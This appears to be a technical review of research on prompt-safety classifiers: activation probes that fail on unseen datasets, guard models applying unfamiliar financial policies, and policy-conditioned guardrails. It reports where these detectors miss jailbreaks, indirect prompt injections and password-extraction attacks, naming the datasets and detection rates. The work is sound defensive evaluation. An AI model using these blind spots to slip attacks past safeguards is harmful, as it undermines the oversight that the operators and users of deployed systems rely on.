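Suppose a developer has four collections of 1,000 prompts each. Two contain only harmless prompts (emails and trivia questions), and two contain only malicious ones (role-play jailbreaks and password attacks). The emails start with a subject line, the trivia prompts are single short questions, the jailbreaks start by assigning the model a character, and the password attacks all come with the same system prompt.

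A classifier could learn to block any text that assigns a character or contains that system prompt. In cross-validation, each test part contains about 200 prompts from each collection, and this rule classifies them all correctly.

The developer then tests the classifier on a fifth collection, emails with malicious instructions hidden in them. These emails start with a subject line and have neither of the two features the rule blocks, so the classifier lets all of them through. If the developer had trained on these malicious emails and left out the ordinary ones, the classifier might block all ordinary email, because every email in its training data would be malicious.

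Let $k$ stand for the collection a prompt comes from. The probability that prompt $x$ is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(\text{malicious} \mid x, k)$$

When a collection has only one label, the last factor is 0 or 1 regardless of the prompt's content. If every collection has only one label, a classifier can label the prompts correctly just by recognising which collection each came from.

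A classifier could score well on Fomin's benchmark just by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Based on the label shares he lists, a classifier that knew only each prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time if it guessed the more common label in that dataset. Scoring each prompt by the share of malicious examples in its dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97, higher than the real probe achieved on datasets it had not seen.

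### Results on four models and 17 datasets

Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models. Cross-validation gave almost the same result for all four, but LODO did not.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

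The last gap should be about 16.9 points, based on the two AUCs beside it. For each model, he reports the layer with the best overall LODO performance, which slightly inflates the LODO results.

The LODO figures also combine two problems, poor ranking within a dataset and differences in score level between classifiers. Fomin ranks the scores from seventeen separately trained classifiers together. If one classifier's scores run higher than another's, the combined AUC falls even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well.

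Results for single datasets are easier to interpret, so the next table gives the Llama probe's accuracy by dataset at a threshold of 0.5. For datasets with only malicious prompts, accuracy is the detection rate. The fourth column has gaps because only some datasets have an official test set. The two accuracy columns use different prompts.

| Dataset | Contents | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
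|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 100% | – | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool output | 100% | – | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | – | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | Password attacks | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections, harmless prompts | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| SafeGuard | Injections, harmless prompts | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
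| Enron | Ordinary emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |

The Enron result resembles the invented example. The probe flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on others from the same archive, and 17.4% when it had not. Without Enron, many of the emails left in the training data contain injections. But the probe still left more than 80% of Enron emails unflagged, so it must have learned more than the email format.

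AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet their detection rates are 48 points apart. Detection on HarmBench was poor even though AdvBench was in the training data. When Fomin left both out of training, detection across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on one dataset of a given attack type therefore helps, but it doesn't ensure good results on another.

Small technical choices also had large effects. Reading the activations a few tokens later, at the last token of the formatted prompt, raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. The language model mattered too. The Llama probe caught almost all injections in tool output, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, so a developer can't safely assume that a result for one dataset will hold after a change of model.

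Some of the loss comes from the threshold. The best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and a single threshold of 0.01 would have raised the overall F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. But changing the threshold would not fix the result on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables, where the probe's AUC was only 0.655. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) criticises evaluations that tune the threshold separately for each dataset, since a live service cannot do this. It uses a single threshold for all 16 of its public benchmarks, with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing as a further check.

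The makers of these datasets also defined "malicious" differently, which may account for some of the errors.

### Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on the same attacks

Fomin ran two of Meta's ready-made guardrails on the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2 looks for jailbreaks and injections. To compare each one fairly with his probe, he set the probe's threshold so that both blocked the same share of harmless prompts. The table shows detection rates in percent.

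| Attack type | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at the same 3.0% false positive rate | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at the same 0.4% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4 | 63.9 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect injections | 27.4 | 60.4 | 37.3 | 20.5 |
| Password attacks | 15.2 | 54.1 | 100.0 | 11.5 |

Llama Guard caught nearly all direct harmful requests, including those in HarmBench, but fewer than three in ten jailbreaks. Its low detection rates on injections and password attacks are less surprising, because it wasn't designed to detect attempts to steal a password from a chatbot.

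According to the paper's introduction, probes outperform both guardrails on indirect injections at matched false positive rates. That is true of Llama Guard, but Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of these attacks and the probe only 20.5%. In the table, the probe beats Prompt Guard 2 only on direct harmful requests, which Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to catch. Neither guardrail could process the tool descriptions in InjecAgent, so only the probe has a result there.

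Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password attacks may overstate how well it detects them. Every one of those prompts includes a system message about a secret password, and the benchmark has no harmless conversations with the same message. A detector that reacted to the system message alone would also score 100%. Meta may also have trained its models on some of these public datasets, whereas Fomin made sure that his probe had not been trained on them.

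Llama-3.1-8B, a general model prompted to act as a judge, caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. With the instructions that led it to catch 93%, it also blocked 18.9% of harmless prompts overall and 91.1% of harmless emails in BIPIA.

### How much shortcuts explain

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers can often describe what a feature responds to, such as role-play or email formatting.

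He first trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using these features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. The information needed for a shortcut is therefore easy to find, but this alone doesn't prove that the safety probe uses it. Emails and trivia questions differ in ways that any good representation of text should capture.

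His second measure checks whether a feature's weight depends on one dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the probe trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. Fomin defines retention as

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight drops from 4.0 to 0.12 without one of the datasets has a retention of 0.03. One of the features Fomin examined had a retention that low, and it depended on the Jayavibhav dataset. He flagged every feature with a retention below 0.5 as a shortcut, which covered 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 flags 14% and a cut-off of 0.7 flags 56%.

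Eight of the 14 features flagged on Llama fired at similar rates on malicious and harmless prompts. The other six fired mainly on malicious prompts, so they looked useful, but they no longer did when one dataset was left out.

A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of the flagged features and supplies nearly all the password attacks. A feature that correctly recognises password theft would also lose its weight if the training data no longer contained password attacks.

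Fomin's own follow-up test is evidence against a simple causal explanation of the gap. Removing all the flagged features on Llama changed the average AUC on datasets with both labels from 0.867 to 0.866, with a rise of 2.8 points on one dataset and a fall of 2.4 on another. If those features had caused the gap, removing them should have raised the AUC.

Redundancy is a likely reason. Suppose two features almost always have the same value and the probe's score is $2z_1 + 2z_2$. Without $z_1$ the score is $2z_2$, which ranks the prompts in nearly the same order. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so many others could carry the same information as the 14 that Fomin removed. The test therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts in general, but it shows that these 14 features alone do not cause the gap. Fomin accordingly does not claim that shortcuts cause it.

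*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly that phrasing drove many of the probes' verdicts. The researchers trained probes on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data. A language model then replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts with innocent ones but kept the sentence structure, so that a request about a bomb became one about bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. After the researchers rephrased the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes flagged no more than about 17% of them.

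These probes had much narrower training data than Fomin's and did worse on HarmBench, catching between 0% and 31% of the prompts. They also flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words, whereas Schwarz's probes, which trained on broader collections, blocked almost none. How much a probe relies on such words therefore seems to depend heavily on its training data. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of the HarmBench prompts correctly, so the probes failed to pick up a distinction that the models could make.

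### Why seven repairs failed

Fomin tested seven methods meant to help classifiers work on new kinds of data, the last one on Gemma and the others on Llama. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the left-out datasets.

| Repair | How it works | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Rewards a representation that hides the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
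| Weighting by size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the square root of size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | Balances kinds of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing flagged features | Sets the suspected shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, while the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, no repair came close to restoring the probes' lost performance.

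Weighting fails because it adds no new examples. If every email in the training data is harmless, counting each one twice or half as much still gives the probe no malicious email to learn from. Class balancing could help even less, because Fomin's standard training already included it.

Domain-adversarial training and subspace projection both try to remove information about the source. Let $S$ be a prompt's source, $Y$ its label and $Z$ the representation that the classifier reads. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. If every dataset carries a single label, the source determines the label, and it follows that

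$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;S)$$

If each dataset has only one label, a representation that contains no information about the source contains none about the label either. Six of Fomin's datasets contain both labels, so the limit isn't absolute here, but removing information about the source still risks removing information about harm.

His measurements support this explanation. About 9.2% of the probe's weight lay in the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing those 16 directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random ones changed it by 0.02 points on average. The effect varied widely across datasets, with accuracy rising 21.4 points on LLMail and falling 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

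Changing the data looks more promising than reweighting it. If developers collected malicious and harmless prompts in the same format from the same source, the format would no longer predict the label. That would probably not eliminate the whole drop in accuracy, because the Jayavibhav dataset already has equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, and accuracy on it still fell by 25 points.

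A later method improves the probe without trying to hide which dataset a prompt came from. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it, then reads the activations at the end of that instruction. The evaluation used LODO on 13 datasets and compared each of the nine that contain attacks with a shared pool of harmless prompts. On Llama, the average AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, and average detection at a 1% false positive rate rose from 31% to 51%.

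Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised the AUC almost as much, but it lowered detection at the 1% rate by 8.4 points. The gain in AUC therefore comes mostly from asking for a classification, while good detection at a strict threshold also requires naming the real classes. The benefit was much smaller on Qwen, and David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap. Their AUCs are not comparable with the earlier 0.912 because David and Fomin calculate AUC differently.

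### A competition with unfamiliar test data

Classifiers that judge a model's output can show the same kind of drop. PAN, an annual workshop that runs text analysis competitions, included a safety task in 2026. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to give participants a request, the reasoning a language model wrote before answering, and its final answer. Participants had to judge whether the reasoning and the answer were safe, so the task did not test filters for requests.

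Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, describes one entrant's results. He trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text classifier, to label whole reasoning traces as safe or unsafe. It scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 for each label:

$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{F1_{\text{unsafe}} + F1_{\text{safe}}}{2}$$

Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common and somewhat less if they were not. The classifier therefore did little or no better than guessing on the test data.

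The training traces had 40 to 56 steps on average and were in a single language. The test traces averaged five steps and covered more than 15 languages. Because length and language changed together, the result can't show how much each contributed.

Condrey's own table contradicts his conclusion that the model with the best validation score, XLM-RoBERTa, did worst on the test. Two weaker models scored lower, at 0.362 and 0.350. Among the four methods with both validation and test scores, the two that did best in validation also did best on the test. Validation was useful for roughly ranking the methods, but it greatly overstated how well they would work.

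His final entry mostly relied on large language models to judge whether the request was harmful and searched the trace for signs of refusal. It scored 0.66 and came third of seven. The winning team scored 0.75.

### How public datasets differ from live traffic

LODO simulates testing on a new public dataset, which isn't the same as testing on real users' prompts. If several datasets come from similar sources or use similar methods, leaving one out is too easy a test, and the result will understate the loss in deployment. If a dataset is stranger than anything users send, the test may be too hard. In his audit, Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All of them were harmless, so some of the harmless prompts in his LODO tests were also in the probe's training data.

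The choice of datasets therefore matters as much as the procedure. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses each test dataset to represent a particular shift. One, for example, contains harmless prompts with words typical of injections. Failures on such datasets are easier to interpret than an average over whatever datasets are public. A company can go further by holding out one customer, product or month of its own labelled traffic from training at a time.

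LODO doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attackers either, because nobody wrote these prompts in response to the probe.

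## Guard models under a financial policy they were not trained on

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should I buy SPY today?" SPY is a fund that tracks large American companies. MLCommons, an industry body whose list of hazards several guard models follow, accepts financial advice from a chatbot if it comes with a disclaimer. An investment bank may need to block the same question, because a bank that doesn't normally give advice could become an adviser by accident if its chatbot answered. The correct label differs even though the text and the user's aim are the same. A guardrail therefore has to apply the rules of the firm that uses it, since recognising harmful wording isn't enough to choose the right label.

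### What a financial firm forbids

The question about SPY comes from tests that Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues ran at the financial data company Bloomberg (*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, 2025). They first listed risks for financial firms. Some categories, such as offensive language, also appear in general policies, while others are specific to finance, including trading advice, disclosure of confidential company information, and misconduct such as insider trading or market manipulation.

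Even within finance, the same request may need different labels at different firms. A fund manager's core business is giving advice, so a chatbot that gives it creates little extra risk. A broker or a software vendor may not be in that business, so the same chatbot could add more risk. A financial firm's policy can also be looser than a general one. For example, a tool that summarises companies may have to answer questions about a company's history of child labour, which many general guardrails would flag.

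Gehrmann and colleagues tested four guard models on 10,400 requests from people trying to make financial chatbots break these rules. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the requests as forbidden. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block. Each model ran once with its own policy and once with financial categories added to the policy in its prompt.

| Guard model | Forbidden requests caught, own policy | With financial categories added | Business questions blocked, own policy | With financial categories added |
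|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

The low detection rates with the original policies are unsurprising, since those policies don't mention most of the financial rules. The results with the added categories are more worrying. ShieldGemma caught 73% of the requests for financial advice or help with transactions, up from none, but it also blocked about 213 of the 649 business questions. The first Llama Guard got worse even on the subjects it was trained to detect, such as violence and weapons, where its detection rate fell from 23% to 1% with the longer policy in the prompt.

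These overall rates somewhat understate how well the models perform, because nearly 1,700 of the forbidden requests were jailbreaking or prompt injection attempts, which even the expanded policies didn't cover. But the models also did badly on categories their developers had trained them for. Llama Guard 3's developers report an F1 of 0.94 on their own test set, but the model scored 0.34 on the comparable category in the financial data.

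Gehrmann and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had tied the models to the policies they were trained on. Their experiment couldn't confirm this, because financial requests might be just as hard for a model without that fine-tuning.

### Guard models against the models they came from

Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. Four of the six authors are from the Bloomberg team. They tested guard models from three families (Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian) alongside general chat models that had no guardrail training. In this section, "untuned" refers to those general models, although their developers had trained them to follow instructions. Every model received each dataset's written policy in its prompt, but ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian received only one category per run.

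Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.77 on a familiar policy. On an updated version of the financial dataset, its F1 was 0.65 in the paper's results table but 0.62 in the paper's text. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.83 on the first test and 0.81 on the second.

The financial requests differ from the familiar ones in content as well as in policy, so the guard model's loss of 12 to 15 points could come from either. The untuned model serves as a control, because harder requests should hurt it too, and it lost only two points. But it was already ahead on the familiar policy, so the gap on the financial test can't all come from the new rules. With the table's figures, the part that appeared with the change of dataset is

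$$(0.81 - 0.65) - (0.83 - 0.77) = 0.10$$

About ten of the 16 points (or 13 of 19, if the 0.62 is right) therefore fit the explanation that fine-tuning made the model worse at applying an unfamiliar policy. The other six come from a weakness the model already had before fine-tuning.

### Misses and false alarms by category

F1 doesn't show how differently the two models behave. The next table shows the share of forbidden requests that each model missed, by category. The last two columns are for two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. Liu and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way and the other with their own method.

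| Category | Llama Guard 3 8B | Untuned Llama 8B | Llama 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 1B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice and transactions | 63% | 39% | 92% | 45% |
| Confidential disclosure | 61% | 30% | 74% | 50% |
| Claims built on a false premise | 74% | 29% | 67% | 32% |
| Financial misconduct | 29% | 2% | 29% | 9% |
| Personal information | 23% | 13% | 17% | 7% |
| Violence, weapons and similar subjects | 20% | 1% | 10% | 5% |

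The guard models did best on the two categories at the bottom, which overlap with the policies they had trained on. They missed far more of the requests for financial advice, where a general policy helps least.

The untuned model missed fewer forbidden requests in every category, but it was much stricter with allowed ones. Liu and colleagues counted 381 violations that it reported wrongly, against 115 for Llama Guard 3 8B. A request can be counted more than once if the model listed several categories. The test set has 2,333 requests, and a model that blocked all of them had a precision of 0.50, so about 1,170 must be allowed. The untuned model therefore blocked at least 12% of the allowed requests and perhaps as many as 33%, while Llama Guard blocked between 7% and 10%.

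The detection rates follow from these counts. If there are $N$ forbidden requests and $FP$ false alarms, the number of forbidden requests caught is

$$TP = \frac{F1\,(N + FP)}{2 - F1}$$

This gives 48 to 53% for Llama Guard, depending on which F1 is right, and 76 to 90% for the untuned model. On a test set with equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests, the untuned model's extra detections outweigh its extra false alarms. But nearly all questions in a bank's real traffic are allowed, and blocking one in eight of those could make the chatbot unusable.

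### Training on policies that change

Ordinary fine-tuning does little to teach a model to use its policy. If every training example comes with the same twelve categories, the policy text carries no information about the label, so the model can learn which requests are harmful while ignoring the list. This causes no errors until the list changes, so a test set from the same source won't reveal it, just as it won't reveal the shortcuts described in the previous section.

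Augmented Policy Training, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the policy during training so that ignoring it leads to errors. They started with 24,096 labelled requests from Aegis 2.0, a public dataset, and made an altered copy of each:

1. For a forbidden request, a program deletes between one and five categories at random, but keeps at least one that the request violates. The request stays forbidden.
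2. The program renumbers the remaining categories. A question about drugs that violated category 5 may now violate category 3, so the model has to consult the list to name the right one.
3. For an allowed request, a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) looks for a plausible rule that would forbid it. It either extends an existing category or writes a new one, and the label changes to "unsafe".
4. If the request is so innocent that no sensible rule would forbid it, the program deletes random categories instead and keeps the label "safe".
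5. The developers train on the originals and the altered copies together, 48,192 examples in all.

One request in the original data asked whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal, which no Aegis category forbids. The altered copy adds a category on the ethical treatment of animals, which makes the same question a violation. The language model made 7,752 such reversals, 4,788 of them with new categories on subjects from manipulation to academic dishonesty.

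These pairs are the core of the method. Let $q$ be the probability of "unsafe" that the model assigns to a request. A model that ignores the policy must assign the same $q$ to both copies, although one has the label "safe" and the other "unsafe". Its average training loss on the pair is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\big] \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

and the best it can do is to answer 50% both times. A model that reads the policy can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes it towards reading.

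The labels change only from allowed to forbidden. Liu and colleagues explain that a forbidden request may violate several rules at once, so making it allowed would take several careful edits. Their model is therefore trained on stricter policies but never on one that permits something previously forbidden. The original Llama Guard's training did include changes from forbidden to allowed.

### What the method gained

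Liu and colleagues tested each ingredient separately on the financial policy, using the 1B Llama model.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary, with every example duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Shuffling the order of categories | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Deleting categories | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Editing rules so that labels change | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
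| Deleting and editing (the full method) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Duplicating the data did not help, so the gain doesn't come from having twice as many examples. Editing the rules without deleting categories produced a model that blocked everything, probably because every altered policy in that training set came with the label "unsafe". The model could have learned that any unfamiliar policy means a violation, and the whole financial policy was unfamiliar. Deleting categories removes this correlation by adding altered policies under which the request is still allowed.

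Some of the link remains, though, since 83% of the altered copies in the full method are still labelled "unsafe", by the published counts. This may be why the model became quicker to flag requests as well as better at telling forbidden requests from allowed ones. With equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests, the false positive rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision, which rises from about 0.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to about 9% with the full method. (The count of violations by category suggests about 5%.) Liu and colleagues report no AUC, so part of the gain in F1 could come from a lower effective threshold rather than from better separation of the two kinds of request.

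The model's improvement at naming the violated category is better evidence that it uses the policy, because a lower threshold alone would not produce the right category. Its F1 on this task was 0.39 under the financial policy, compared with 0.19 for the untuned 1B model and 0.02 after ordinary fine-tuning. On the familiar Aegis policy, the new method performed almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with the same F1 for the verdict (0.87) and a slightly lower F1 for the category (0.78 compared with 0.80).

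The result for Google's Gemma-2-2B is less encouraging. It scored 0.80 on the financial policy after Augmented Policy Training and 0.81 without any tuning. For this model, the method prevented the drop in performance under new policies that fine-tuning causes, but it did not improve on the untuned version.

The financial policy was also not entirely new, because the developers used 800 labelled financial requests as validation data while they built the method. The model never trained on these requests, but they could have influenced which version the developers kept. The ready-made guard models did not have this possible advantage.

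### Medical ethics and government rules

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report results on two more datasets that were not part of that validation. MedSafetyBench has 900 requests that violate principles of medical ethics. AIR-BENCH 2024 has 4,395 requests that violate rules taken from government regulations and company policies. The table gives the share of requests each model blocked and, in brackets, its F1 for naming the violated category.

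| Model | Medical ethics | Regulations and company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68% (0.30) | 61% (0.54) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57% (0.12) | 66% (0.32) |
| Llama 1B, untuned | 95% (0.12) | 90% (0.06) |
| Llama 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 94% (0.10) | 60% (0.09) |
| Llama 1B, Augmented Policy Training | 99% (0.14) | 77% (0.23) |

Both datasets contain only forbidden requests, so a model that blocked everything would score 100%. The untuned 1B model blocked at least 90% of both sets but almost never named the right category on the second, as one would expect from a model that blocks nearly anything. Without allowed requests from the same fields, no one can rule out that explanation for this result or for the 99%.

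On AIR-BENCH, the new method clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning by both measures. It did not beat the Llama Guard models at naming categories, although the appendix presents its result as better than Llama Guard 3 1B's. The larger Llama Guard named categories best on both datasets. A firm that sends medical complaints to one team and privacy complaints to another might therefore prefer it, even though it missed about a third of the requests.

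A proper test of a medical policy would pair these requests with legitimate ones from doctors and patients. The next section describes such tests for biology and computer security.

### The same image under two policies

All the tests described so far change the requests along with the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the content fixed while the policy changes. Its benchmark has 2,000 cases built from 265 images, 262 of which are allowed under some policies and blocked under others. For instance, a policy for medical education allows nudity in a medical context, while a policy for family services blocks the same picture. The benchmark tests image guardrails, but a text guardrail faces the same problem with the question about SPY.

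Three models answered simple factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rules to those answers to produce the labels, so when an image's label changes from one policy to another, the cause is always a difference in the rules. Human reviewers who answered the same questions agreed with the labels 88 to 90% of the time, so a small part of every tested model's apparent error may be error in the labels.

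The main measure is the Policy Shift Score. For each image and type of risk, the researchers form every pair of cases with opposite labels and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right. The score is the average share of correct pairs.

A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same answer, gets exactly one right, and scores 0. A model that flips a coin for each answer scores 25% on average. A score far below 25% therefore suggests that a model nearly always repeats its verdict regardless of the rules. The table shows percentage scores on twelve policies that Song and colleagues kept out of their own model's training.

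| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 50.7 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 0.28 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 50.2 | 45.4 | 4.3 | 0.13 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 54.2 | 10.2 | 3.3 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.0 | 37.1 | 22.6 | 0.54 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 27.0 | 11.8 | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 74.2 | 55.9 | 6.0 s |
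| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 0.16 s |

The three guard models at the top were right about half the time, which is no better than chance here. About half the cases are violations, so blocking every image would score an F1 of about 67, higher than GuardReasoner's 54.2.

Among general models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did little better than the guard models, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini often changed their verdicts when the rules changed. A general model will therefore not necessarily follow a new policy, and the untuned Llama model's good result on the financial policy may not carry over to other models or to images.

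PolicyShiftGuard is Song and colleagues' own model, which they trained on pairs with the same image and opposite labels. An extra term in the training loss compares the score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, $s^+$, with the score under the permitting one, $s^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the two scores differ by at least the margin $m$ in the right direction. Like Augmented Policy Training, this penalises a model that ignores the policy, but more directly because the loss depends on both scores at once. When the researchers trained on the same pairs without this term, average F1 over familiar and new policies was 59.2 instead of 76.9, which was lower than the 72.9 the model scored before training on the pairs.

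The guard model trained on varied policies has the highest average F1 in the study, 76.9, but much of its lead comes from familiar policies. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the sixteen policies of the kind it trained on and 69.9% on the twelve new ones, where Gemini reached 78.3%. It still handled more of the paired cases correctly than Gemini. Specialised training on varied policies therefore helped considerably, but accuracy still fell on new ones.

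### Models that take the policy with each request

Developers now advertise many guardrails as adaptable, but what an operator can change varies by product. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform where each request can set its own active categories and threshold. A bank can therefore switch off a category it doesn't need, but switching categories on or off can't add a rule that none of them covers. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a fixed list of categories plus an optional field for extra rules in ordinary language. Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as input but, according to *AdaGuard* (2026), still classifies by its built-in categories.

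OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two models that apply a policy supplied by the operator. They write out their reasoning about how the policy applies before returning a label, and the operator can choose how much reasoning they do. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tested the smaller model, placed the detailed policy in a developer message, separate from the text to be labelled. The operator's main task is then to write a good policy, and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the nonprofit ROOST, gives advice on wording and length.

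OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* tests models on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports scores of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 43.2% for GPT-5, a much bigger general model. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these scores suggest. If a model were right about each of five policies 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

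The lead over GPT-5 is small and was measured on OpenAI's own unpublished test set. Still, the result shows that specialised training doesn't have to make a model worse at following policies. The guard models that did badly in finance had learned one fixed policy, while OpenAI trained these models to work from whatever policy they are given.

### Choosing between a specialised and a general model

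The financial results suggest that a bank with a new policy and no labelled data would do better with a capable general model than with a ready-made guard model, provided it can tolerate the false alarms. Llama Guard 3 8B was less accurate than an untuned model of the same size, so using it would not save compute. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian need more compute than their size suggests, because they must run once per request for each of the financial policy's eight categories. Running eight checks also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of allowed requests, independently of the others, the eight together would flag about 15%.

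Augmented Policy Training is a better option for a bank that can train its own guard model. With it, the 1B Llama model scored about the same as the untuned 8B model (0.83 against 0.81), with an eighth of the parameters and probably fewer false alarms. Liu and colleagues chose small models because a guardrail has to check every request in real time. They leave open whether larger models would benefit from the method, and the Gemma result suggests that models that already follow policies well benefit less.

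Some models are more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict, but they take much longer. In Song and colleagues' test, reasoning first raised the general model Qwen3.5-35B's average Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8 and its time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds. Their own model did worse when they trained it to reason than when they trained it to answer at once.

OpenAI's models are cheaper to run than their total size implies. The larger model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, it fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip. But TechInformed reports that OpenAI acknowledges the cost and delay of running the models on everything, and that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can do better on some complex risks. OpenAI recommends running lightweight filters first and calling the reasoning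 model selectively, an arrangement much like the cascade Kramár and colleagues built.

This arrangement can fail under a new policy. A lightweight filter trained on a general policy would give "Should I buy SPY today?" a low score and let it through, so the question would never reach the model that was given the bank's rules. The bank would have to train the filter on its own rules too, or have it send every request about investments to that model, however harmless the request looks.

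## Biology and computer security requests that look alike

A legitimate security tester and a criminal can send a chatbot the same request. In the bank's case, the correct label for a question about SPY depended on the firm's rules. Here the rules stay the same, and the correct label depends on facts the guardrail may not have.

### What the text leaves out

Computer security requests often don't reveal who is asking. Anthropic counts penetration tests (authorised break-ins) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) as daily work for security professionals. It separates legitimate work from harmful work by who does it and under what authorisation.

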